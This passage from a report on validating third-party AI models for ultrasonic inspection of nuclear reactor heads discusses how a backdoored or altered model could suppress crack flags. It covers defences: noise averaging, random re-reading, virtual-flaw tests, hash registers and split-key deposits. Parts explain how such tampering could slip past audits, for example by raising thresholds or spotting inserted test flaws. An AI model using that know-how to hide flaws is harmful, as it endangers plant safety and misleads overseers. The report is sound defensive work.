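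*t* = 2√(*s*² + *d*² + *y*²) / *c*

For flat steel with *s* = 10 mm, *d* = 5 mm and *c* = 5.9 mm per microsecond, the echo takes 3.79 microseconds when the pair is level with the tip and 4.15 when it is 5 mm past it. The lateral wave always takes 3.39 microseconds. The program would search for echoes that follow this curve and report any that the AI model had not flagged.

Such a program is not trained on data, so nobody can poison its training, and an engineer can read every line of it. But it works only when dangerous cracks produce echoes that have the expected shape and stand out from the noise. Weld metal can distort that shape, and harmless features can produce similar echoes. Setting the program to catch cracks with faint echoes would probably produce too many false calls for it to be useful. The industry needs machine learning largely because simple rules cannot reliably separate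 cracks from everything else.

A plant could still use the program to look only for strong signals. This would catch a model that ignored a large, clear crack, but not one that ignored only small or faint cracks.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The plant can also make a backdoor harmless by changing how it uses the model. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the model's answers. If the trigger changes the input much less than the noise does, inputs with and without the trigger get nearly the same averaged answer, so the trigger stops working. The method needs only query access to the model and a few extra runs.

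Averaging over noisy copies assumes that the plant knows how large a change the trigger makes. An attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger. Raising the noise level makes the model less accurate, which is a particular problem in ultrasonic testing, where the echo from a small crack may barely exceed the natural noise. Averaging also does not correct a blind spot, because the model would miss the crack in nearly every noisy copy too.

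Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, take a different approach that relies on the correct answers having a known mathematical structure. Suppose the correct answer is always *f*(*x*) = 3*x*, counting in a cycle of seven so that 7 becomes 0. For any *r*,

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

A user who doesn't trust the model on the input 5 can find *f*(5) by first picking a random *r*, say 4. The model gives *f*(2) = 6 and *f*(4) = 5, and the difference is 1, the correct value of *f*(5). The user never deliberately submits 5, so a backdoor at 5 has no special effect. In a much longer cycle, a model that is right on 99 percent of inputs would give two correct answers at least 98 percent of the time. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common result would make an error very unlikely.

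The defence works even against undetectable backdoors, and it doesn't require access to the weights. But nobody knows a comparable rule for cracks. When two ultrasonic recordings are added together, their labels don't determine the correct label for the result.

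## Would analysts and routine checks notice a bad algorithm?

If a model flags about 3 percent of the data and the analyst reads only that, nobody looks at the other 97 percent. This weakens a common reply to concerns about a bad algorithm, which is that a human makes the final decision. *Human-in-the-Loop*, a paper on AI-supported testing, holds that ultimate responsibility stays with the human, and EPRI leaves the final decision on every flag to a qualified inspector.

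Analysts would quickly notice an algorithm that flags too much. If the share of data it flagged rose from 3 to 13 percent, they would have more than four times as much to read and would probably ask why. Suppressing a crack would only slightly reduce their reading, so they would have no reason to question the algorithm.

### When the analyst still reads everything

A suppressed flaw is easier to catch when the model only supports or double-checks a full human analysis, because the data the analyst reviews still includes the crack. In the Ringhals qualification, according to EPRI Journal, candidates had access to the whole data set as well as the flagged areas. This access helps only if analysts review the unflagged data, and they can miss a crack even when they review all of it.

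In November 2018, the Palisades plant in Michigan found a leak in its reactor head, caused by a crack in a penetration tube that analysts had missed in eight inspections over 11 years (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022, *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination*). The crack was visible in the recorded data. The analysts' training had focused on flaws that start on the outside of the tube, so they mistook this inside crack for a harmless effect of the tube's shape. At Shearon Harris in North Carolina, analysts missed a 0.26-inch indication in 2012, possibly because of noise, cramped quarters and long hours. Neither plant had an independent review of the data.

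These cases also support using AI, since EPRI's model flagged every flawed region in data from a US plant with a similar history. A sound model can therefore correct human mistakes, but it is less certain that people would correct those of a bad model.

### Experiments with faulty aids

In the closest experiment, a German study, Bertović (2016, *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*) asked 70 trainees to check an automated aid's results on seven eddy current images of a weld. The images contained 36 indications of real defects. Bertović had in fact written the aid's reports, with seven deliberate errors: three missed flaws, two wrong sizes and two false alarms.

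Bertović excluded two trainees who seemed to have misunderstood the task. The rest accepted an average of 1.75 of the aid's three misses, so they caught only about 42 percent of them, even though they had all the images. Everyone accepted at least one error. Telling half the group that the aid was "almost always correct" made no significant difference to how they rated it.

Screen recordings of 44 trainees showed that those who accepted more of the aid's misses had zoomed in on fewer indications. This fits automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated result instead of checking it carefully. But about 71 percent of the trainees changed at least one size that the aid had measured correctly, so they were not simply deferring to it. The experiment had no group working without the aid, and experienced analysts might do better.

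Studies in other fields did compare people working with and without an aid. Bertović describes British research by Alberdi and colleagues (2004), in which experienced readers examined 60 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. A computer aid marked 10 cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 11 and missed nine. Readers using the aid found significantly fewer of the 20 wrongly marked or unmarked cancers than readers without it. In a flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues (1999), participants without an aid detected 97 percent of events, while those with an imperfect aid detected 59 percent.

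Research specific to AI in NDE is at an earlier stage. *Human machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues, 2025) studies how to divide work between people and machine learning for aerospace composites. NRC (2026) scheduled a 20-minute industry talk on human factors and AI for its January meeting. There appears to be no published experiment in which certified nuclear analysts worked with a model deliberately made to miss flaws.

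According to research that Bertović reviews, people tend to check an aid less after good experience with it. The analysts at Ringhals fit this pattern, as they stopped double-checking the model within several days. Their confidence may be justified, but that depends on how many flaws the data contained. If there were none, even re-reading all the data could not show whether the model misses flaws. If there were a few and the model flagged them all, that would be only weak evidence that it detects flaws reliably, just as it would be in a qualification trial.

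### The false call rate as a warning

ENIQ advises watching the false call rate as an early warning because flaws are rare, which gives a model far more chances to make a false call than to miss a flaw. EPRI saw a 13 percent flag rate with an unfamiliar inspection set-up, which fits this reasoning.

Other failures do not raise the false-call rate, so a low rate does not prove that a model is working well. The Oak Ridge network that missed every flawed image of one pipe also made no false calls. Of the two Box versions that Elen compared, the one that missed flaws made fewer false calls.

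A plant could also investigate falls in the flagging rate, in case someone has raised the threshold, but they would be hard to interpret. EPRI's retraining in the 2022 trial more than halved the share flagged with no loss of detection, and someone hiding flaws could produce the same fall. The rate also varies widely between heads, and it may hardly change if an algorithm ignores only one rare kind of crack.

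Checking where the flags are would be more informative. Most flags in EPRI's trial came from weld interfaces and mechanical marks, which should still be there at the next outage. The model also flagged old repairs. If several of these features were no longer flagged, the plant would have good reason to suspect a change in the algorithm or the probe set-up. This check takes little effort because a computer can compare the flag locations from the two outages, but it would also miss an algorithm that ignores only one kind of crack.

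### Re-reading a random sample

To look for suppressed flaws directly, analysts can re-read some of the unflagged data. Suppose they re-read a random fraction *s*, the algorithm has suppressed *m* flaws, and an analyst who opens a flawed region recognises the flaw with probability *r*. If the flaws are scattered independently, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *sr*)^*m*

With a tenth of the data and perfect recognition, the chance is 10 percent for one flaw and 41 percent for five.

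Analysts are unlikely to recognize every flaw. *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* (Sanquist and Harrison, 2021) cites early research in which experienced radiologists missed 30 percent of the abnormalities on chest X-rays. The last column of the table assumes the same miss rate. The times are scaled down from the earlier estimate of 117 hours for a full reading of one reactor head.

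| Unflagged data re-read | Analyst time | One flaw, perfect recognition | At least one of five, perfect recognition | At least one of five, 70% recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 hour | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 11 hours | 10% | 41% | 30% |
| 25% | 28 hours | 25% | 76% | 62% |
| 50% | 57 hours | 50% | 97% | 88% |
| 100% | 113 hours | 100% | 100% | Over 99% |

These times may be too high. They are based on an estimate of 90 minutes per penetration, which comes from interviews with seven examiners. The examiners generally said they could review an entire weld *within* that time.

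A 10 percent audit is therefore a poor way to find a single crack in a single outage, but its chances improve if the crack is there for years. Analysts missed the Palisades crack at eight inspections. If a utility audited a new random tenth of the data at each of eight inspections, it would have a 57 percent chance of reviewing the region with the crack at least once. If it instead divided the data into ten parts and reviewed a different one each time, the chance would rise to 80 percent, but it would have to keep the order secret from anyone who could alter the algorithm.

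The chance of including a flaw also depends on how the utility draws the sample. If it picks whole penetrations and all five flaws are in the same one, the chance of including any of them falls from 41 percent to about 10 percent. Smaller pieces spread the sample more widely, but an analyst needs enough of the surrounding image to recognise an arc. The utility should choose the sample only after the model has finished, so that the software can't treat those regions differently. It could also mix flagged and unflagged regions without labels, so that the auditor doesn't assume the unflagged ones are clean.

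If the model reports scores, analysts can look first at regions just below the threshold. In the earlier invented example, where someone raises the threshold from 3 to 4, reading every region that scores between the two would raise detection of 2 mm flaws from 50 percent back to 84 percent. Only about 13 in 10,000 undamaged regions would fall in that range. Analysts would find missed flaws with far less reading than if they sampled at random, but this method fails if the altered algorithm gives cracks very low scores, so a plant would also need to re-read some regions at random.

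### Virtual flaws as live tests

A utility can also insert virtual flaws into some of the outage's recordings before the model processes them. Only the person who inserts them knows where they are. The flaws test the model and, if it flags them, the analyst as well.

The number of virtual flaws needed depends on the change the utility wants to detect. For example, it could insert 20 virtual flaws, each 2 mm deep, and investigate if the model flags 13 or fewer. If the threshold is still at the approved value of 3, the chance of a false alarm is about 3 percent. If the threshold has been raised to 4, the test has a 94 percent chance of revealing the problem. Reviewing 20 extra flags would take about 80 minutes at four minutes each. Someone also has to prepare the virtual flaws, but can do most of that work before the outage.

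Virtual flaws may be easier for the model to detect than real ones. EPRI's head-penetration model was trained partly on virtual flaws, so new ones made with the same software would be a weak test. An altered model might even identify the inserted signals as artificial. Virtual flaws made with different software, or real crack signals that the developer has never had, would be a better test. PNNL describes making virtual flaws by digitally altering the responses of physical flaws, which an international research programme, PIONIC, tried in a demonstration exercise. Even realistic virtual flaws don't test the model on kinds of crack that the utility leaves out.

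The utility must also prevent test signals from affecting decisions about the reactor. It should keep the original recordings, remove the virtual flaws from the results before anyone reports them, and re-analyse the original data where the virtual flaws appeared, in case one covered a real flaw.

Virtual flaws could also help analysts stay alert. Sanquist and Harrison cite advice from aircraft inspection that frequent signals and good feedback can protect against declining attention. Ordinary outages provide little of either because real cracks are rare.

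### Comparison with earlier outages

A growing crack changes the recording even if the model never flags it. Analysts at Palisades compared each inspection with the previous one, but the crack's growth was hard to see because each change was small. The growth was clear when investigators looked at a longer run of inspections. For example, if a crack grew by 0.4 mm between inspections and measurements varied by about 1 mm, no single comparison would be convincing evidence of growth, but over seven intervals the crack would grow by 2.8 mm, which is more than the measurement variation.

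Some examiners compare new data with all past results, but Sanquist and colleagues found no standard practice across inspection companies. Analysts may also rely too heavily on earlier conclusions. In a study of radiology errors that Sanquist and Harrison cite, such overreliance accounted for 6 percent of errors, and failure to consult earlier images or reports accounted for 5 percent. An analyst could avoid both problems by judging the new data first, then looking at the old recordings, and reading the old reports last.

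The comparison with earlier recordings must include data the algorithm did not flag, because otherwise analysts would never compare a region where it has suppressed a crack. Comparing everything by eye would take at least as long as a full reading, so a separate program would have to align the recordings and mark the changes. If it marked 1 percent of the data, analysts could check those places in a little over an hour. However, differences in probe position or contact could produce many more marks, and the program would not mark a crack that has stopped growing.

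### A second independent analysis

Independent review is the remedy most often proposed for human error. Sanquist and Harrison report that one inspection company routinely has two analysts read all encoded data at the same time, and neither sees the other's results until both have finished. Czeszumska presents AI as a way to make such reviews practical, because each analyst needs only about two minutes per penetration.

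That saving exists because both analysts read only what the model flags. The second analyst might correct the first one's judgment of a flag, but neither will see a crack that the model missed. To guard against a bad algorithm, the second analyst has to read the unflagged data or use a model from an unrelated developer.

A second analyst is less independent if they know the first result. Bertović cites a 1986 survey in which 66 percent of inspectors thought they were unlikely to find indications that another inspector had missed. In Bertović's own experiment on checking a colleague's work, the checkers did better than the colleague, whose results contained 13 errors. The checkers may have worked harder because the mistakes were obvious, and a model that is nearly always right would give them less reason to do so.

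The checks compare as follows for a head with 78 penetrations:

| Check | Extra analyst time | Suppressed flaws it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second analyst reads the same flags | 2.6 hours | All of them |
| Software comparison with earlier outages, 1% of data marked | 1.2 hours | Cracks that have not changed |
| 20 virtual flaws | 1.3 hours, plus preparation | Kinds of crack not included in the test |
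| Random re-reading of 10% | 11 hours | About nine in ten in any one outage |
| Second analyst reads everything | 117 hours | Cracks that the analyst fails to recognise |

A sensible routine would be for analysts to read all the data in the first outage with a new model, as the Ringhals analysts initially did, and again after any unexplained change. In other outages, the utility could combine virtual flaws, software comparison and a 10 percent re-reading. Including the 2.6 hours for the flagged data, this would take about 16 hours of analyst time per head, compared with 117 for one full reading.

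## How could validation of third-party algorithms be organised?

A third-party inspection model is hard to validate because the parties involved have information to protect. The vendor keeps the model's weights and its recordings of real cracks confidential. The utility may not want plant data to leave the site. The organiser of the blind trial has to keep the flaws in the test specimens secret. The regulator needs evidence it can trust, but the other parties control nearly all of it.

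Bringing the model to the data avoids part of this conflict. The vendor can deliver the model on a sealed computer, and the validator can run it on secret recordings without opening the computer. The vendor then learns nothing about the flaws, and its weights stay encrypted. But someone still has to choose the recordings and judge the results, and every organisation that could do so has interests of its own.

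### Who could validate a model?

| Validator | Independence | Skill | Access | Cost | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | None | Knows the model best | Weights and training data | Lowest | Set by its contracts |
| Utility | Separate from the vendor, but gains from shorter outages | Knows the plant; may lack machine-learning specialists | Plant data, rarely the weights | High if every utility repeats the work | Responsible for the plant's safety |
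| Industry body | Good, unless it helped to build the model | Long experience of trials | Secret specimens | Shared by its members | Utility remains responsible |
| Independent qualification body | Good, though the industry usually pays | Strong in inspection; may need to hire machine-learning specialists | Written case and secret specimens | A fee for each qualification | Answers for its certificate; utility remains responsible |
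| National laboratory | Good | Strong in both fields | Own specimens; needs the vendor's cooperation | Public money | Usually only advises |
| Regulator | Independent of both vendor and utility | Few specialists | Legal power to demand evidence | Public money or fees | Would have to review its own work after a failure |

The vendor's tests belong in the written case for qualification, but they can't be decisive because the vendor profits if the algorithm passes. The utility knows the plant and is responsible for its safety, so it is the natural party to check the installed software. Having every utility repeat the full qualification of the same model would be wasteful.

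A qualification body can be an independent company, a permanent unit inside the utility or a panel set up for a single case. ENIQ advises that an in-house body needs a quality system that protects it from commercial and operational pressure. ENIQ's *Qualification Levels and Approaches* (2025) links the choice of body to risk. The utility, sometimes in agreement with the regulator, sets a qualification level based on how much assurance the inspection must provide, and higher levels generally call for a more independent body. A model that screens data from a reactor head would presumably need a high level, which favours an outside company.

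Even an outside company may not be fully separate from the industry. Swedish regulations require an independent and impartial qualification body, which the radiation safety authority must approve. But the quality requirements for that body appear in the Swedish nuclear power companies' *PBM2 Qualification Scheme for Qualification of NDE Systems in Sweden* (2021), so the utilities help write the rules for the organisation that judges their inspections. This isn't necessarily harmful, because the utilities also have a strong interest in finding cracks, but it makes the authority's approval an important safeguard.

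The regulator is better placed to audit validation than to carry it out, because if it ran the trials itself, nobody would be left to review them independently. Under ENIQ's methodology, a certificate is evidence for the regulator, not regulatory approval.

National laboratories can provide expertise that a qualification body lacks. Smith, Martinez and colleagues, in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, set out what an outside team at Sandia National Laboratories would want to do with a model:

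1. Inspect the training and evaluation data.
2. Compare them with data from the place where the model will work.
3. Review the source code.
4. Train and evaluate the model independently, in conditions as close as possible to those of its actual use.
5. Review any methods for explaining the model's behaviour and estimating its uncertainty.
6. Record the risks and recommend remedies.

Smith and colleagues would ideally begin the assessment before deployment, because many of the developers' decisions are hard to reconstruct from the finished system. This requires far more access than a sealed computer gives. As a compromise, the assessors could read the data and code at the vendor's premises and take nothing away. Swedish nuclear power companies already require confidentiality agreements for every member of the qualification body's staff.

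Validation would probably work best if an independent qualification body ran the trial and a national laboratory advised on machine learning. The utility would check the installed copy, and the regulator would audit the whole arrangement.

### EPRI's two roles

EPRI runs the American industry's performance demonstrations and also develops inspection models. US utilities funded the programme from 1991, and the first qualifications followed in 1994. According to EPRI Journal, EPRI's facility in Charlotte, North Carolina, holds more than 700 mock-ups and has conducted over 20,000 qualifications, covering more than 1,000 people and 100 procedures. Few organisations could match its experience or stock of specimens.

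EPRI also led both the development and the validation of the head-penetration model. EPRI Journal describes helping to develop AI as one way the demonstration programme is evolving, so the two activities are now close together. Carl Latiolais, who leads the programme, and his team are prioritising a process for requalifying AI after each change to the algorithm. EPRI may therefore help to write the rules its own model must follow.

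Developers who know roughly which flaws the secret specimens contain might unintentionally choose similar training data, and the model would then score better in the trial than in a plant. A competing vendor might also doubt that EPRI would judge its product by the same standard.

EPRI Journal's account of the programme doesn't discuss this conflict, but it describes some safeguards. EPRI moved its testing and specimen storage into a single secure building in 2011, and it keeps the tests blind. The Swedish Qualification Centre, a separate organisation, formally qualified the model at Ringhals. EPRI is also a non-profit, which weakens the financial motive but doesn't remove an organisation's wish to see its own work succeed. The simplest remedy would be for another organisation to set and mark the trial whenever EPRI has helped develop the model.

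Trueflaw, EPRI's partner, also makes realistic cracks for test specimens, so a qualification body has to make sure that a model's developer did not supply the flaws used to test that model. The Swedish body already approves the suppliers of test specimens, so it could easily add this check.

### Approved laboratories in voting and gambling

Elections and casinos have long relied on laboratories to test software that the public can't inspect. In the United States, makers of voting machines pay federally accredited laboratories to test their products, and the Election Assistance Commission certifies those that pass. The laboratory also produces a "trusted build" by compiling the program from its source code in a controlled setting. Election officials can then compare hashes to check that the installed software matches that build.

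The system has failed at several points. In 2003 an audit in California found that the manufacturer Diebold had installed uncertified software in all 17 counties that used its machines. In 2007 it emerged that the federal commission had barred the laboratory Ciber from approving new voting systems. Ciber had tested most of the country's voting systems but could not document that it had carried out all the required tests.

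The hash check can also go wrong. In 2020 an examiner for the state of Texas reported that staff of the manufacturer ES&S usually ran the check on its voting machines. The company's script could report a match even when the file of expected hashes was missing. A nuclear utility should therefore have its own staff run the check, with a tool that the vendor did not write. Before relying on the tool, they should confirm that it raises an alarm for a deliberately altered file and for a missing one.

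In gambling, the best-known frauds involved insiders. Ronald Harris, who checked slot machine software for Nevada's Gaming Control Board, rigged some of the machines in the early 1990s. Eddie Tipton, a security official at an association that served several US state lotteries, hid code in the computers that drew winning numbers. The code affected draws on only a few days a year, and an outside firm's audit did not prevent the fraud. Investigators found the code years later because Wisconsin had kept one of the computers.

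Both cases are reasons not to let one person at a validator test a model, record its hash and hold the only reference copy. Two people from different teams could do each of these jobs together. The Wisconsin case is also a reason to keep the actual machine, because the evidence might have been lost if the computer had not been kept.

### From submission to withdrawal

Sweden already has many parts of a workable scheme, although they were designed for inspection systems in general. The existing steps in this table come from the Swedish rules and ENIQ's methodology.

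| Step | Exists today | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Written case and inspection procedure | Hashes of the full software package; a list of earlier attempts |
| Sealed blind test | Secret specimens and supervised trials | The tested computer never returns to the vendor |
| Deposit | The body archives documents and trial data | A working reference copy and a divided key |
| Register | A database of certificates | A public list of approved hashes |
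| Check before use | The utility verifies the equipment it receives | Comparison with the register by the utility's own staff |
| Report of anomalies | Reports of technical deviations | Specific triggers for software |
| Withdrawal | Temporary or permanent loss of the certificate | New analysis of past recordings |

Suppose a vendor wants approval for version 4 of a model that analyses data from reactor heads. The Swedish scheme assigns duties to the utility, the inspection company, the qualification body and a separate inspection body that reviews the results, but it has no role for a company that supplies only software. The inspection company would therefore submit version 4 as part of its own system, and would have to require the vendor by contract to report every change. It could submit a new model before a utility has hired it, because the Swedish nuclear power companies allow inspection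 companies to seek qualification at that stage.

In a sealed blind test, the vendor delivers version 4 of the algorithm on a sealed computer, and the qualification body runs it on secret recordings. The body then keeps the computer so that trial data in its memory cannot leak. This also gives the body a reference copy of the algorithm on the exact hardware that passed.

The body must also limit what it tells the vendor about a failure. If the trial contains 29 flaws, a pass or fail result gives the vendor one bit of information. A list of the flaws the model missed could give up to 29 bits, which the vendor could use to tune the next version to the same trial. *Qualification Process* (Hjern, 2022) describes the Swedish Qualification Centre's rule that its report on a failed qualification must not suggest corrections, because the centre might later have to judge its own advice. When the centre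 qualifies equipment, procedure and personnel as a single system, a failed system can repeat the trial only once within a year. A similar limit for models would reduce the chance that a poor one eventually passes by luck.

The sealed computer is enough for comparing answers, but an investigator who suspects a backdoor may need the unencrypted weights. The vendor could deposit an encrypted copy and split the key among three parties so that any two of them can recover the key together.

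For example, suppose the key is 17 and the arithmetic runs in a cycle of 31, so that 31 becomes 0. A trusted computer picks a random slope, say 5, and calculates points on the line

*f*(*x*) = 17 + 5*x*

It gives the vendor *f*(1) = 22, the qualification body *f*(2) = 27 and the regulator *f*(3) = 1, and then erases the key. Two points determine a line, so any two parties can recover the key, 17. One party alone learns nothing about the key, because every possible key has a line through that party's point. Real keys are much longer. The regulator and the qualification body could therefore open the copy even if the vendor refused or had gone out of business.

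Before accepting the deposit, the body should decrypt it once with the vendor present and confirm that it runs and gives the same answers as the sealed computer. Otherwise it might discover after an incident that the deposit is useless. Hjern's list of the minimum contents of the Swedish qualification file includes certificates, test specimen drawings and data from the practical demonstrations, but not a copy of the software.

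The public register's entry for version 4 would give its hash, certificate number, status, and the components and probes it covers, but would not need to name the plants that use it. The register should publish one hash for the whole package. If it published a separate hash for each file, a competitor could discover the contents of a short settings file by hashing versions with likely thresholds until one matched.

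The status matters because a withdrawn model still has the hash that the body approved. The body should sign each entry and record every change in an append-only log. A utility that keeps dated copies of the log could then detect changes to old entries. The Swedish scheme already provides for a register of valid qualifications, which could be the starting point.

Before the outage, the utility's staff compute the hash, compare it with the register and run a set of fresh challenges. ENIQ already makes the plant operator responsible for verifying the equipment it receives, so these checks would make an existing duty more precise.

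Nuclear safeguards offer a useful precedent, because at some facilities the IAEA shares measuring equipment with the operator or national authorities but must still be able to reach its own conclusions. To do so, it can copy the signal before the operator's software processes it, seal the equipment and protect the data with digital signatures. A utility could similarly copy the raw ultrasonic recordings before they reach a contractor's computer and later run them through the reference copy of the algorithm.

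These protections can reveal interference but can't always preserve the evidence. In 2021 Iran removed four IAEA cameras from a centrifuge workshop at Karaj after what it described as sabotage. One camera had been destroyed, and its data storage was missing. The IAEA knew it had lost the record but could not recover it. The utility should therefore keep at least one copy of the inspection recordings somewhere the contractor can't reach.

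In Sweden, an inspection company that can't follow the qualified system must file a deviation report with a technical justification. The Swedish Qualification Centre assesses the consequences and may require corrections. It also considers whether the problem affects other utilities that use the same procedure, and informs them if it does.

For an AI model, the triggers for a report should include a wrong hash, an unexpected answer to a challenge and a crack found in a region the model did not flag. The utility should report these even if the inspection result seems unaffected. One plant might dismiss a single odd result, but the same result at three plants would suggest a problem with the model.

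The Swedish Qualification Centre can withdraw a certificate permanently or suspend it during an investigation. Hjern gives several possible grounds, including evidence that the technique can't detect a type of flaw it is qualified for. The centre informs the affected utilities, the inspection company and the radiation safety authority.

If the body withdraws version 4, the inspections that relied on it are also in doubt. Utilities that had kept their recordings could run them through another qualified model. If each of 78 penetrations is stored in one file that takes a minute to process, a whole head would take 78 minutes. Analysts would still have to review the new flags, but nobody would have to scan the reactor again.

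### When does a new version need a new trial?

Vendors will want to improve their models far more often than they replace ultrasonic equipment. ENIQ's *Strategy and Recommended Contents for Inspection Procedures* (2026) already has relevant rules for changes to written procedures. The certificate should name the procedure and its revision number, and any change that may affect the qualification outcome needs a fresh assessment and a new certificate. Purely editorial changes may not need one. ENIQ strongly recommends reporting all changes to the qualification body so that it can decide which are minor.

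The same approach would suit models, because a vendor may honestly consider a change minor when it isn't. The Swedish rules distinguish requalification, for changes that leave the important parameters largely the same, from a new qualification. Hjern gives changed evaluation criteria as one reason for a new qualification. Retraining seems to be such a change, because ENIQ describes training as the process that provides a model's analysis criteria. A retrained model therefore applies new criteria even if nobody edits the written procedure.

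The following division is a proposal, not a current rule:

| Change | Evidence to request | New trial |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of the report | Same flags and scores on stored recordings | None |
| Security update or new library | Scores within an agreed tolerance and no changed flags | None, or partial if a flag changes |
| Decision threshold | New threshold applied to the scores from the original trial | Partial |
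| Weights | Fresh blind trial and a comparison with the old version | Full trial of the model |
| Probe, component or type of flaw | New written case and trial | Full trial of the whole system |

Every row produces new software, so even a change of layout needs a new hash in the register.

A changed threshold is relatively easy to assess because the scores stay the same. If the body kept every score from the original trial, it could calculate what the new threshold would have flagged. If the vendor wants to raise the threshold, the body would need to check the flaws that scored just above the old value.

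After retraining, the body should compare the two versions flaw by flaw. Suppose they both process recordings of 100 flaws. The new version finds five that the old one missed, but misses two that the old one found. Its detection rate is three percentage points higher. If the versions were equally good, however, each of the seven disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance of at least five favouring the new version would be

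(21 + 7 + 1) / 128 = 23 percent

The result is therefore weak evidence of an improvement. The two lost flaws also deserve investigation whatever the average is, particularly if they are of the same kind.

This comparison can't replace a fresh blind trial, because the vendor may have learned something from the earlier trial. The analysts' qualification could probably remain valid if the new version marks data in the same way and flags a similar share of it.

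The number of trials could grow quickly if each plant needs its own version of an algorithm. Elen lists retraining models for dissimilar metal welds among PNNL's next steps, to find out whether they need site-specific requirements. If they do, ten plants that each update their model once a year would need ten trials a year, and the qualification body would have to supply secret flaws for each trial.

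### A second model that keeps learning

In ENIQ's option for continued learning, the qualified model (M1) stays frozen while a second model (M2) learns in parallel, without contributing to inspections. ENIQ does not specify the details.

One of those details is where M2 gets its labels. If analysts read only what M1 flags and the rest is labelled as undamaged metal, M2 would learn to miss the same flaws as M1. A crack that M1 missed at eight inspections would appear in M2's training data eight times as undamaged metal. The developer should therefore train M2 only on regions that an analyst has read, and add recordings of known flaws.

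Plant data would mostly help M2 make fewer false calls, because the data from many outages might contain no real cracks. A qualification body would therefore have to test separately how well M2 detects cracks.

M2 can still provide useful evidence before its trial. A utility could run it on the recordings after the official analysis has ended, and ask analysts to examine every region that only one of the models flagged. This would comply with the rule against using M2 in the inspection. But if M2 found a real crack that M1 had missed, the utility would have to report the crack and investigate M1.

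Learning from plant data also complicates ownership and security. The vendor would want M2's weights, but the utility might object to a competitor benefiting from its data, so they would need to settle this in their contract. Someone who could alter the labels at one plant might also corrupt the next version for every customer. The developer should record which inspections contributed to each version so it can remove suspect data and retrain.

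### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can avoid reviewing every update to a medical device separately. A manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally needs a new authorisation, but since late 2022, US law has expressly allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

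The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- A description of the planned modifications.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

A plan for a reactor-head model might allow retraining on recordings from the same type of tube and probe, but prohibit changes to the architecture, preprocessing and threshold. The new version would have to find every flaw the old one found in a sealed set of recordings, and flag no more than 5 percent of data from undamaged heads. If it failed, the plant would keep using the old version. Such a plan could cover retraining like EPRI's during the 2022 field trial.

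The main weakness of the medical model is that the manufacturer tests each update itself. There is also little public evidence yet of how well devices have performed after such updates. In a nuclear version, the qualification body should hold the sealed recordings and run the test itself. This would take much less time than a full qualification, because the body would already have agreed the method and the pass mark. It would also fit ENIQ's rule that technical changes always go to the qualification body.

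A plan also has to prevent gradual decline. If each update could lose up to 1 percent of the flaws that its predecessor found, ten updates could reduce detection to

0.99^10 = 90 percent

of the original level, although every step had passed. The body should therefore compare each new version with the one that passed the last full trial, and require another full trial after a set number of updates or years. No nuclear inspection scheme appears to use such plans yet.

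### Industry standards for AI in inspection

Organisations that write standards for nondestructive testing have begun to address AI, but most of their work is general or unfinished. ENIQ's guidance on machine learning is still in its first issue, according to *ENIQ reports*, SNETP's current list of the network's publications.

The American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT) is developing a standard on the use of AI and machine learning. When ASNT announced the project in January 2024, it planned to cover data collection, model choice, validation, deployment, maintenance and risk assessment. It intended the standard as a blueprint for later ones on particular inspection methods. *AI Adoption Can Strengthen NDT Engineering Discipline*, a 2026 column by Tsipursky, still calls it a proposed standard. Even after the standard is published, ultrasonic inspection may still need a more specific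 one.

Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and offshore installations, published a guidance note in 2026 on machine learning in nondestructive examination. It covers development, verification, validation, deployment and governance, and says that qualified people and organisations remain responsible for the results. The advice is voluntary and does not replace any regulatory or qualification requirement. A utility could use it as a checklist when negotiating with a vendor, but would have to write any points it wanted to enforce into the contract.

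The outlines of the ASNT standard and the Lloyd's Register note both cover validation and deployment, but neither specifically mentions proof that the deployed model is the one that passed validation. The Lloyd's Register note also covers traceability and cybersecurity, which could lead a careful user to require such proof.

In its guide to software that helps people recognise defects in radiographs, ASTM (2021) already anticipated systems that continue to learn after qualification. A proposal listed by BSI, the British standards organisation, would update a 2004 European technical report on measuring the reliability of nondestructive testing to include the evaluation of AI. A common measurement method would make it easier for a qualification body in one country to accept trial results from another, provided both had tested software with the same hash.
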